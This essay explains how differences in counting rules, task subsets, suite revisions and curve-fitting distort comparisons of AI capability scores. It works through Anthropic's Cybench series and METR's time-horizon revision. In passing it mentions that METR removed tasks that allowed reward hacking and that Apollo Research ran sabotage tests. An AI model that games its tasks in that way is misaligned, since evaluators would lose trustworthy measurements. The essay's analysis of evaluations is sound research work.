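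The counting rule can also change which model scores higher. On Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 shorter tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20. But Astra was more reliable on most tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it the higher average success rate in all three categories: 100% against 94% in network attacks, 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% against 51% in evasion.

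Sol's three averages in that assessment are four to six points below those in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. Chance, a change in the challenges, or a change in the test setup could explain the differences. An analyst comparing Sol with Astra should take both models' figures from the same assessment.

Scores with the same label, such as pass@1, can also be calculated by different rules. For SWE-bench Verified in the o3 card, OpenAI averaged older models' results over only the attempts that produced a valid patch (a non-empty change to the code), but averaged results for o3-mini and later models over all four attempts. A model with one correct patch, one wrong patch and two empty ones would score 50% by the older method and 25% by the newer one.

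Partial credit creates more ways to count successes. ExploitBench checks for 16 milestones on the way to a working attack, and OpenAI pooled the milestones that a model reached across five attempts. If one attempt reached eight and another reached four different ones, the model scored 12 out of 16, even though no single attempt reached more than eight. Under the revised rule that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, a model that gains full control of the program in any one attempt earns all 16.

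Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reported the highest score from up to five attempts in its sabotage tests of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that some models had only one attempt on some tests. The highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so those models were at a disadvantage.

Anthropic tested ten models on SCONE-bench, a set of 405 challenges in attacking smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. It counted each model's best of eight attempts at each contract. Together, the models produced exploits for 207 contracts. That total pools up to 80 attempts per contract, so it is not a score for any one model.

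| Test | Attempts per task | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI capture-the-flag, April 2025 to March 2026 | 16 | pass@12, described in the 2025 cards as "over the best set" |
| OpenAI cyber range, April 2025 | 16 or 30, depending on the scenario | pass@12; pass@1 if the model had solution code |
| OpenAI cyber range, August 2025 | 30 | pass@12; pass@1 if the model had hints |
| OpenAI cyber range, December 2025 and March 2026 | 16 | any success counts |
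| CVE-Bench, run by OpenAI | 3 in 2026 | pass@1 |
| ExploitBench, run by OpenAI | 5 | milestones pooled across attempts |
| SCONE-bench, run by Anthropic | 8 | best of eight |
| AISI cyber ranges | 10 | number of attempts that complete the range |

OpenAI changed how it counts successes on its cyber range twice within a year. A scenario that a model solves on average once in 30 attempts has an expected score of 33% under pass@12 and 42% under "any success in 16". The scenarios also changed.

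If per-task counts are available, the analyst can recalculate every score under one rule. Without them, the analyst can use the limits to judge whether a comparison is worth keeping. Suppose one model has a pass@12 of 60% and its successor has a pass@16 of 70%. The successor's pass@12 must lie between 59.5% and 70%, so the change could be anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of ten points, before sampling error. If the successor's 70% were a pass@1 score, its pass@12 would be at least 70%, a gain of at least ten points. If the first model's 60% were a pass@1 score and the successor's 70% a pass@12 score, the successor's pass@1 could be anywhere from 9.5% to 70%. In that last case, the analyst should break the series between the two models.

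## Task subsets and revised tests, with a Cybench series worked through

Two scores can follow the same counting rule but come from different tasks. Developers often run only part of a public test, and they repair or rebuild their own tests between models, usually keeping the name. Cybench has 40 tasks, for example, but Anthropic has published scores for subsets of 34, 35, 37 and 39.

### Different tasks under one name

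Cybench tasks vary so widely in difficulty that a score can depend heavily on which ones are missing. Zhang and colleagues took 17 tasks from a HackTheBox competition, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. They rated each task by the fastest human team's solving time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

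Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models, solved seven of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. Leaving out five of the hardest tasks would have raised its score to 20% (7 of 35), while leaving out five that it solved would have lowered it to about 6% (2 of 35).

Other hacking tests have similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines results from about fifteen such tests and records how each developer ran them. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI leaves out six of the 40 web applications and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code. Its scores are comparable with one another as long as the 34 applications and the setting stay the same, but not with scores from a tester who ran all 40 applications or gave the model descriptions.

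A rebuilt test makes scores harder to compare than an incomplete one does. OpenAI selected its capture-the-flag challenges from a public collection, NYU CTF Bench, by filtering it. Epoch AI separates the results into an original setup, which OpenAI used for o3 and earlier models, and a refactored (rebuilt) one, which OpenAI used from GPT-5 onwards. OpenAI's wording of the counting rule did not change, so a reader who checks only the label "pass@12" would not notice the break. In Epoch's division, no model has a score under both setups, so the effect of the rebuild alone is unknown.

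A model's published score can change even when the tasks stay the same. OpenAI (2024) warns in its o1 system card that exact results for the model in public use may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. When several OpenAI cards give different scores for one model, Epoch uses the most recent. This rule includes corrections, but it can also introduce scores from a later version of the model or a different set of tasks.

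Some suites also contain tasks that no model could solve. In ExploitGym, models must turn 898 known vulnerabilities into attacks that run the attacker's own code. Its creators told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch divides each model's successes by 65% of 898, or about 584. A model with 292 successes would score 33% on the full count and 50% on Epoch's. Because Epoch uses the same divisor for every model, the adjustment doesn't change their order, but it makes them appear closer to the ceiling.

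### Keeping common tasks, setting limits or starting again

The cleanest remedy is to score every model on the tasks that all of them attempted. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this to compare downloadable models with closed models released earlier. AISI has 96 short hacking tasks but counted only 70 so that it could include older results. Each model had five attempts per task under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

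AISI then checked the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Each downloadable model still matched the same closed models, so the estimated gaps do not seem to depend on the choice of tasks or the small budget. Success rates could have risen for every model without changing these matches, so the check is less informative about the rates. AISI also changed the tasks and the budget together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

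Restricting a series to tasks shared by all its evaluations can leave out newer, harder tasks, and the series then reaches its ceiling sooner. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks are at its expert level. The method also requires results for each task, or a tester willing to rerun the old models.

An analyst who has only the totals can still apply the limits for missing tasks. If a model solves all 35 Cybench tasks it attempts, its score on the full suite of 40 lies between 87.5% and 100%. The width of this range depends only on the share of tasks missing, so five missing tasks out of 40 always leave a range of 12.5 percentage points, and the six missing from CVE-Bench leave 15.

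These ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty about a gain. If two models attempted the same 35 tasks, the analyst knows the exact difference between them on those tasks, whatever they would have done on the other five. If the reports do not name the omitted tasks, the analyst can still work out the smallest possible overlap. Sets of 35 and 37 tasks from the same 40 must share at least 35 + 37 − 40 = 32.

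The limits also assume that removing one task does not affect a model's results on the others. That is reasonable for Cybench, where each task is a separate challenge, but it fails for Anthropic's test of attacks on Firefox, where a model sees a collection of crashes and chooses which to exploit. Almost every successful run by Claude Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher. Anthropic hypothesises that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the alternatives more thoroughly once those bugs were gone.

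For a revised suite, the analyst can treat each changed task as missing. If nobody has said how many tasks changed, all of them may have changed, so the possible score ranges from 0% to 100%. The analyst should then end the old series and start a new one, as with OpenAI's challenges at GPT-5. An overlap model, scored on both versions, can link the two series. METR used this method to measure the effect of revising its own suite.

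### Anthropic's Cybench scores

Anthropic's scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview need all these remedies. The 3.7 Sonnet card counts the tasks that the model solved at least once. The Claude 4 card, with 30 attempts per task, uses the same rule, and so does an addendum on Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, discusses results for one, 10 and 30 attempts, but its text gives exact figures only for pass@10.

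In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic switched to pass@1 for Cybench, although pass@30 remained the general rule for hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes both pass@1 and pass@30 scores. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again reported pass@1, but gave the model 10 attempts per task, compared with 30 for the three older models in the same chart.

| Document | Model | Score | Tasks | Attempts per task | Counting rule |
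|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet card, February 2025 | 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 14 solved (41%) | 34 | not stated for Cybench | solved at least once |
| | 3.7 Sonnet | 15 solved (44%) | 34 | not stated for Cybench | solved at least once |
| Claude 4 card, May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 solved each (56%) | 39 | 30 | solved at least once |
| Opus 4.1 addendum, August 2025 | Opus 4 | 16 solved (46%) | 35 | 30 | solved at least once |
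| | Opus 4.1 | 18 solved (51%) | 35 | 30 | solved at least once |
| Post, October 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 37 | at least 10 | pass@10 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 37 | at least 10 | pass@10 |
| Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 39 | 30, by the general rule | pass@1 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 82% | 39 | 30, by the general rule | pass@1 |
| Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 | 30, by the general rule | pass@1 |
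| | Opus 4.5 | 79% | 37 | 30, by the general rule | pass@1 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 | 30 | pass@1 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 100% | 37 | 30 | solved at least once |
| Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 | 10 | pass@1 |

Missing tasks cannot explain the difference between the table's two scores for Opus 4. The model solved 22 of 39 tasks in May and 16 of 35 in August. If the August set dropped four of the May tasks, at least 18 successes would remain. If it dropped five and added the one task missing in May, at least 17 would remain. The possible ranges for the full suite also don't overlap, at 55% to 57.5% from the May result and 40% to 52.5% from the August one.

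Anthropic does not explain the difference. If it reran the model, chance may explain part of the drop, because a model that solves a task once in 30 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 30. A change in the scaffold, token budget or grader could also have lowered the score. Opus 4's score fell by about 11 points, nearly twice the gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in the August addendum. A chart that joined the May score for Opus 4 to the August score for Opus 4.1 would show a decline from 56% to 51%, even though Opus 4.1 solved two more tasks than Opus 4 in the addendum's side-by-side comparison.

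Opus 4.5 also has two scores. Its 82% on 39 tasks is equivalent to about 32 solved tasks. Even if Anthropic had dropped two tasks that the model always solved, about 30 of 37 would remain, or 81%. The other published score, 79%, is lower than that even after allowing for rounding, so Anthropic must have changed something else, for example by running the model again or including the task it had previously left out.

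The reported task counts may be wrong. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes 15 web challenges and four network challenges but charts results out of 13 and six. The card also says that Anthropic did not run one of the 40 Cybench tasks, which leaves 39. That statement repeats the Claude 4 card word for word, although Anthropic's October post had used 37 tasks, so the figure of 39 may be left over from the earlier card.

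Finally, Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that its scores for older models may not match those it published earlier, because it found that the grader had marked some successful submissions as incorrect. Fixing such errors can only raise a score, so a chart that joins uncorrected old scores to the Mythos Preview result may exaggerate the gain.

### Two sets of rules

A series can follow a strict rule, which admits only scores that measure the same quantity on the same tasks, or a permissive rule, which includes every model and shows the resulting uncertainty as a range.

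| Decision | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | pass@1 | tasks solved at least once |
| Tasks | one set, from one document | any subset, with a range for all 40 |
| Attempts | 30 for every model | any number |
| Several scores for one model | the score published beside the others in the series | a direct count of solved tasks if there is one; otherwise the widest range |
| Grading errors | no mixing of scores from before and after the correction | mixing allowed, though upper limits for older models may be too low |
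| Scores printed only in charts | excluded | excluded |

The last decision leaves out the corrected scores of the three older models in the Mythos Preview chart. An analyst who accepts values read from a chart could use those scores to build another strict series on 35 tasks.

Both versions follow Anthropic's strongest models. They omit Sonnet 4, which tied with Opus 4, and Sonnet 4.6, which scored slightly below Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, another hacking test.

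| Model | Release | Strict: pass@1 on 37 tasks | Permissive: tasks solved, out of 40 | Permissive: percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | no score | 15 to 21 | 37.5% to 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | no score | 16 to 23 | 40% to 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | no score | 18 to 23 | 45% to 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | 29 to 40 | 72.5% to 100% |
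| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% | 30 to 40 | 75% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 37 to 40 | 92.5% to 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | excluded | 35 to 40 | 87.5% to 100% |

Two of the permissive lower limits require a calculation. Sonnet 4.5's pass@10 of 76.5% on 37 tasks gives a total of 28.3 tasks. Each task can add at most one to that total, so the model must have solved 29 or more tasks at least once. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.5's pass@1 of 79% means it solved at least 30.

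### What the strict series shows

Under the strict rule, only three models remain, covering five months. The share of failed attempts fell from 40% to 21% and then to 7%. Each score averages 1,110 runs (30 attempts at each of 37 tasks), so chance variation between runs gives a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, far smaller than the gains of 19 and 14 points.

The first score is the weakest part of this series. Anthropic reports 60% for Sonnet 4.5, the same as in the previous card, which used a set of 39 tasks. If Anthropic copied the score instead of recalculating it, the correct score for 37 tasks would be between about 58% and 63%, assuming the only change was dropping two tasks. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would still be at least 16 points. These bounds don't account for the grading errors, which may affect all three scores.

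The series extends back to 3.7 Sonnet if we relax the criteria slightly and assume that the 37 tasks in the October post are the same ones. That model's pass@10 of 35.9% implies a pass@1 between 4% and 36%, so Sonnet 4.5 gained at least 24 points in pass@1 over seven months. The ratio between the two scores is much less certain. Anthropic wrote that the success rate had doubled, which is correct for pass@10, but pass@1 could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.7 to 14.

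### What the permissive series shows

The permissive series covers 14 months, but the first three models cannot be ranked because their ranges overlap. The series shows a clear jump at Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 would have solved at most 23 of the 40 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 at least 29, a gain of at least 15 percentage points.

Undetected grading errors could weaken that conclusion, since a task wrongly marked as failed would raise the upper limit for Opus 4.1. But other evidence supports it. In the October post, Anthropic compared the models on the same 37 tasks and found that Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten. Anthropic had also assigned researchers to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, which is a plausible cause of the improvement.

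A chart of headline scores would show the biggest jump at Opus 4.5, one model too late. Taking each model's first score that is not a pass@10 gives 44%, 56%, 51%, 60%, 82%, 93% and 100%, with the largest rise, 22 points, at Opus 4.5. But the first three scores count tasks solved at least once, while the other four are pass@1. Under the first rule, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored at least 78% (29 of 37 tasks), a rise of about 27 points over Opus 4.1 instead of the 9 shown. That would have left at most 22 points for all later models combined.

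The ranges also prevent a false decline at the end of the series. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solved every task they attempted, and Mythos Preview has a lower minimum only because Anthropic ran it on two fewer tasks.

### Where saturation ends the series

The series that counts tasks solved at least once ends at Opus 4.6, which reached 100% in February 2026, so no later model can score higher. The pass@1 series was still seven points below 100%, but Anthropic already considered the test saturated. After Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt, Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

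Cutting the attempts per task from 30 to 10 matters little for Mythos Preview's average, since the model succeeded in all 350 runs, but it makes the success rate on each task less certain. Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 74%, while 30 out of 30 would raise that minimum to about 90%. The perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the model never fails at these tasks.

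An analyst can also put an upper limit on how much of the last gain Cybench could have measured. Opus 4.6's 93% on 37 tasks is equivalent to solving about 34.4 of them. Even if Anthropic removed two tasks that Opus 4.6 always solved, the model's score on the remaining 35 would be at least 92%, after allowing for rounding. Mythos Preview's lead on those tasks is therefore at most eight points, and corrections to the grading of Opus 4.6 would only reduce it.

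On the Firefox test, the same two models differed much more. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. In earlier work on the same browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI describes a similar problem in comparing Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since nearly saturated tests made it hard to see how far apart the models were.

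A trend line fitted to pass@1 scores through April 2026 would show progress slowing, with gains of 19, 14 and at most about eight points, just as a harder test showed a large improvement. Opus 4.6 is the last usable point in the strict series. Mythos Preview should appear on a chart at the ceiling with an upward arrow, and the trend line should be fitted without it.

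## How a new task suite changed METR's trend

When models approach the ceiling of a task suite, a tester can continue the series by adding harder tasks, but the new tasks may also change the slope of the trend. We can measure this effect for METR's January 2026 revision because METR remeasured 14 earlier models on the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1.

### From test results to a horizon

METR fits the logistic success curve, p = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^β), to each model's results separately. Given a model's 50% horizon H and slope β, its horizon at any other success probability q is

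H_q = H × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.6.

With such a shallow slope, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. A model that solves half of all four-minute tasks has a 50% horizon of four minutes. If its success rate at that length falls to 40% and β stays at 0.6, the horizon drops to about two minutes.

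METR also groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Adding tasks to a family reduces the weight of the existing ones, even if they haven't changed.

### What METR changed

METR (2026) reported in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. For the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 40 got a new definition and 26 got a new human time, including 13 that got both. METR mostly removed or revised tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

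The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and used estimates for the rest. The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, these intervals do not account for errors in the task lengths.

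At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and some had been far behind the best models at release.

### A steeper line since 2023

The table gives METR's doubling times under both suites, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them. The last column converts the doubling times into growth per year.

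| Period | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days, using old results for the earliest models | 3.6 times and 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 4.6 times and 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 10 times and 17 times |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new suite. That figure is roughly the reduction in the doubling time. The growth rate, in doublings per year, is 26% higher.

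The full-period trend barely moved, partly because METR used its earlier results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both fits. Those three models are by far the earliest, so they strongly affect the slope. METR found that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well. Someone who checked only the 2019 to 2025 doubling time would conclude that the new suite made no difference.

Forecasts based on the trend depend on which task suite was used to measure it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, takes both its task lengths and its horizon trend from Time Horizon 1.1, so that the two refer to the same distribution of tasks. Combining the new task lengths with the old trend would mix two different distributions.

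### Which models tilted the line

METR published horizons under both suites for seven models. The last column expresses each change in doublings, the unit that matters for the slope.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
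| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

The new suite lowered the oldest models' horizons and raised the newer models' horizons, which shortened the doubling time. If it had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the line would have moved up or down on a logarithmic chart and the doubling time would have stayed the same.

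METR's two trend lines also include different sets of models, which could have affected the slope. Fitting a line to only these seven overlap models removes that difference and gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones, so the growth rate is again 26% higher. The two GPT-4 versions account for about three quarters of the change in slope, because their horizons changed a lot and their release dates are far from the others. GPT-5 accounts for about 13%.

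The lower estimates for the two GPT-4 versions cannot explain the faster trend since 2024, because both versions came out in 2023. But the estimate for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, also fell, from about nine minutes to five.

An invented example shows how a different mix of tasks can do this. A tester doubles the number of four-minute tasks in a suite. A weak model solves 50% of the old ones but only 30% of the new ones, so its success rate at that length is 40%. With β at 0.6, its horizon falls from four minutes to about two. The tester also doubles the number of three-hour tasks. A strong model solves 50% of the old ones and 70% of the new ones, which raises its horizon from three hours to about six. The strong model's lead over the weak one has grown by two doublings, although neither model has changed.

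METR thinks something similar happened. It thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

The relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for AI also helps explain why the GPT-4 versions moved so easily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Their fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are scarcely harder for AI. They conclude that raising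 the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Both GPT-4 versions have horizons inside the flat region, where their success rates change little with task length. A small change in the results can therefore move the 50% point by several minutes. So most of the tilt in the seven-model line comes from the part of the scale where human time predicts difficulty least well.

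### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, falls within the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the old figure of 165 days falls outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. Neither comparison properly tests the difference between the two estimates.

Each interval shows how much the estimate might vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, though, including the 53 that METR updated. If some of the shared tasks happen to favour recent models, they steepen both lines, and that error largely cancels when one doubling time is subtracted from the other. For two estimates A and B,

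Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term is larger when the estimates tend to err in the same direction.

The widths of METR's intervals imply standard errors of roughly 21 and 14 days. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two doubling times would have a standard error of 25 days, and chance could plausibly explain the observed gap of about 34 days. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 13 days, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. METR's release post does not give the correlation, but an analyst can estimate it from METR's public data by repeatedly drawing task families at random, calculating both doubling times from each draw, and measuring how much their difference varies.

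Even a clear difference would not show which trend is correct, because each describes progress on a different pool of tasks. An analyst making a chart should take every point from the same suite. Trying both doubling times is safer for a forecast, since a third suite could easily give another value.

### Separating the software from the tasks

METR tested five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. It also ran the new tasks under both for three of those models. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes.

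| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

METR tested whether each model's scores on the old tasks differed between the two programs by more than chance would explain. The tests were paired, meaning they compared a model's scores on the same task under each program, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

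METR also compared the two programs task by task and found a significant difference on only three tasks. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, an imbalance that METR attributes mainly to GPT-4o and o3.

The estimated effect of the software on o3's horizon depends on which change comes first. Changing the tasks first raises o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and changing the software then adds three more. Changing the software first lowers it to 78 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it to 119. The new tasks account for 22 minutes of the 25-minute net increase in the first order and more than all of it in the second. Which change had the larger effect is less clear for GPT-4o, because its horizon falls to about six minutes whether METR changes only the software or only the tasks.

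The new software cannot have caused the 35% drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. METR ran that model on the new tasks under Vivaria, before the model was withdrawn, so the drop must come from the change in tasks or from chance. Overall, METR attributes only a relatively small share of the changes to the new software.

### A mistake in the curve-fitting

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The fitting procedure had included regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates. This penalty grew with β² and made every curve too shallow.

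When the curve declines too slowly, the error in the 50% horizon depends on the model's strength. A strong model is tested mostly on tasks shorter than its horizon and usually succeeds, so its curve reaches 50% too late. A weak model is tested mostly on tasks longer than its horizon and usually fails, so its curve reaches 50% too early. This error inflated recent horizons and lowered some early ones, which made the trend look steeper.

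The January comparison used the uncorrected method for both suites, so the mistake probably explains little of the difference between them. But a series that combines January's figures with later ones would contain another break, so the analyst needs to record the date of the analysis as well as the version of the suite.

### Other curves

Later that March, METR described another weakness of the logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the predicted success rates for long tasks low.

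METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried 11 alternative curves and fitting methods. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The choice mattered less for most other models. To see which curve predicted best, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

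Nguyen and Fithian repeated this kind of test with 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of them. Two statistical models that also allowed a curved relationship between human time and difficulty had better average scores than the shared slope on all 12. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. METR had also tried flexible curves, but Nguyen and Fithian think those performed worse because METR fitted a separate curve for each AI model.

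The counting rule also affects the length of the horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. Averaged across models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the single-attempt horizon on the old suite and 2.39 times shorter on the new one. Switching rules between models would therefore introduce a much larger error than using the stricter rule throughout.

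### Opus 4.6 at 12 hours or seven

About 15% of the new suite is public. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one task and succeeded in 25% of attempts at another, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at both. Training on the tasks could have explained these gains, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR points out that Opus 4.6 is generally good at problems that involve optimising a program or process, and suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

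More attempts at the same tasks would do little to reduce this sensitivity. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent given the task's length, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. METR similarly reports that GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solves another third and sometimes solves the rest.

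The size of the latest step in the trend depends heavily on whether Opus 4.6's horizon is taken as 12 hours or seven. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. An increase from five hours to 12 is about one and a quarter doublings, while an increase from five to seven is about half a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 on all tasks, which includes both figures.

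### Errors in the task lengths

METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR uses a researcher's estimate, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed task lengths are the most likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list.

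To estimate the effect, METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added more random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The adjustment reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. METR considers the technique very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so errors in the task lengths may have made the most recent part of the trend steeper.

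METR's task lengths also leave out the attempts in which people failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for those failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the doubling time.

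If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times would understate how much longer those tasks take an average expert. Strong models' horizons would then be too low relative to those of weak models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. This possible error in the slope remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

### What METR now treats as reliable

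METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. Analysts should show results above 16 hours with their full intervals but exclude them from the trend fit. Results below 16 hours can also be imprecise, as Opus 4.6's is.

Old and new figures can also appear together. METR's results page has charts for both suites, and its FAQ gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to the old suite's figure and far below the new suite's.

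On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that depend on judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

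A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with January's 131. The difference may again reflect both newer models and different tasks, so the analyst needs overlap models. Suitable ones are becoming harder to find, because the strongest models are near the ceiling of Time Horizon 1.1 and much weaker ones may fail almost all of the week-long tasks.

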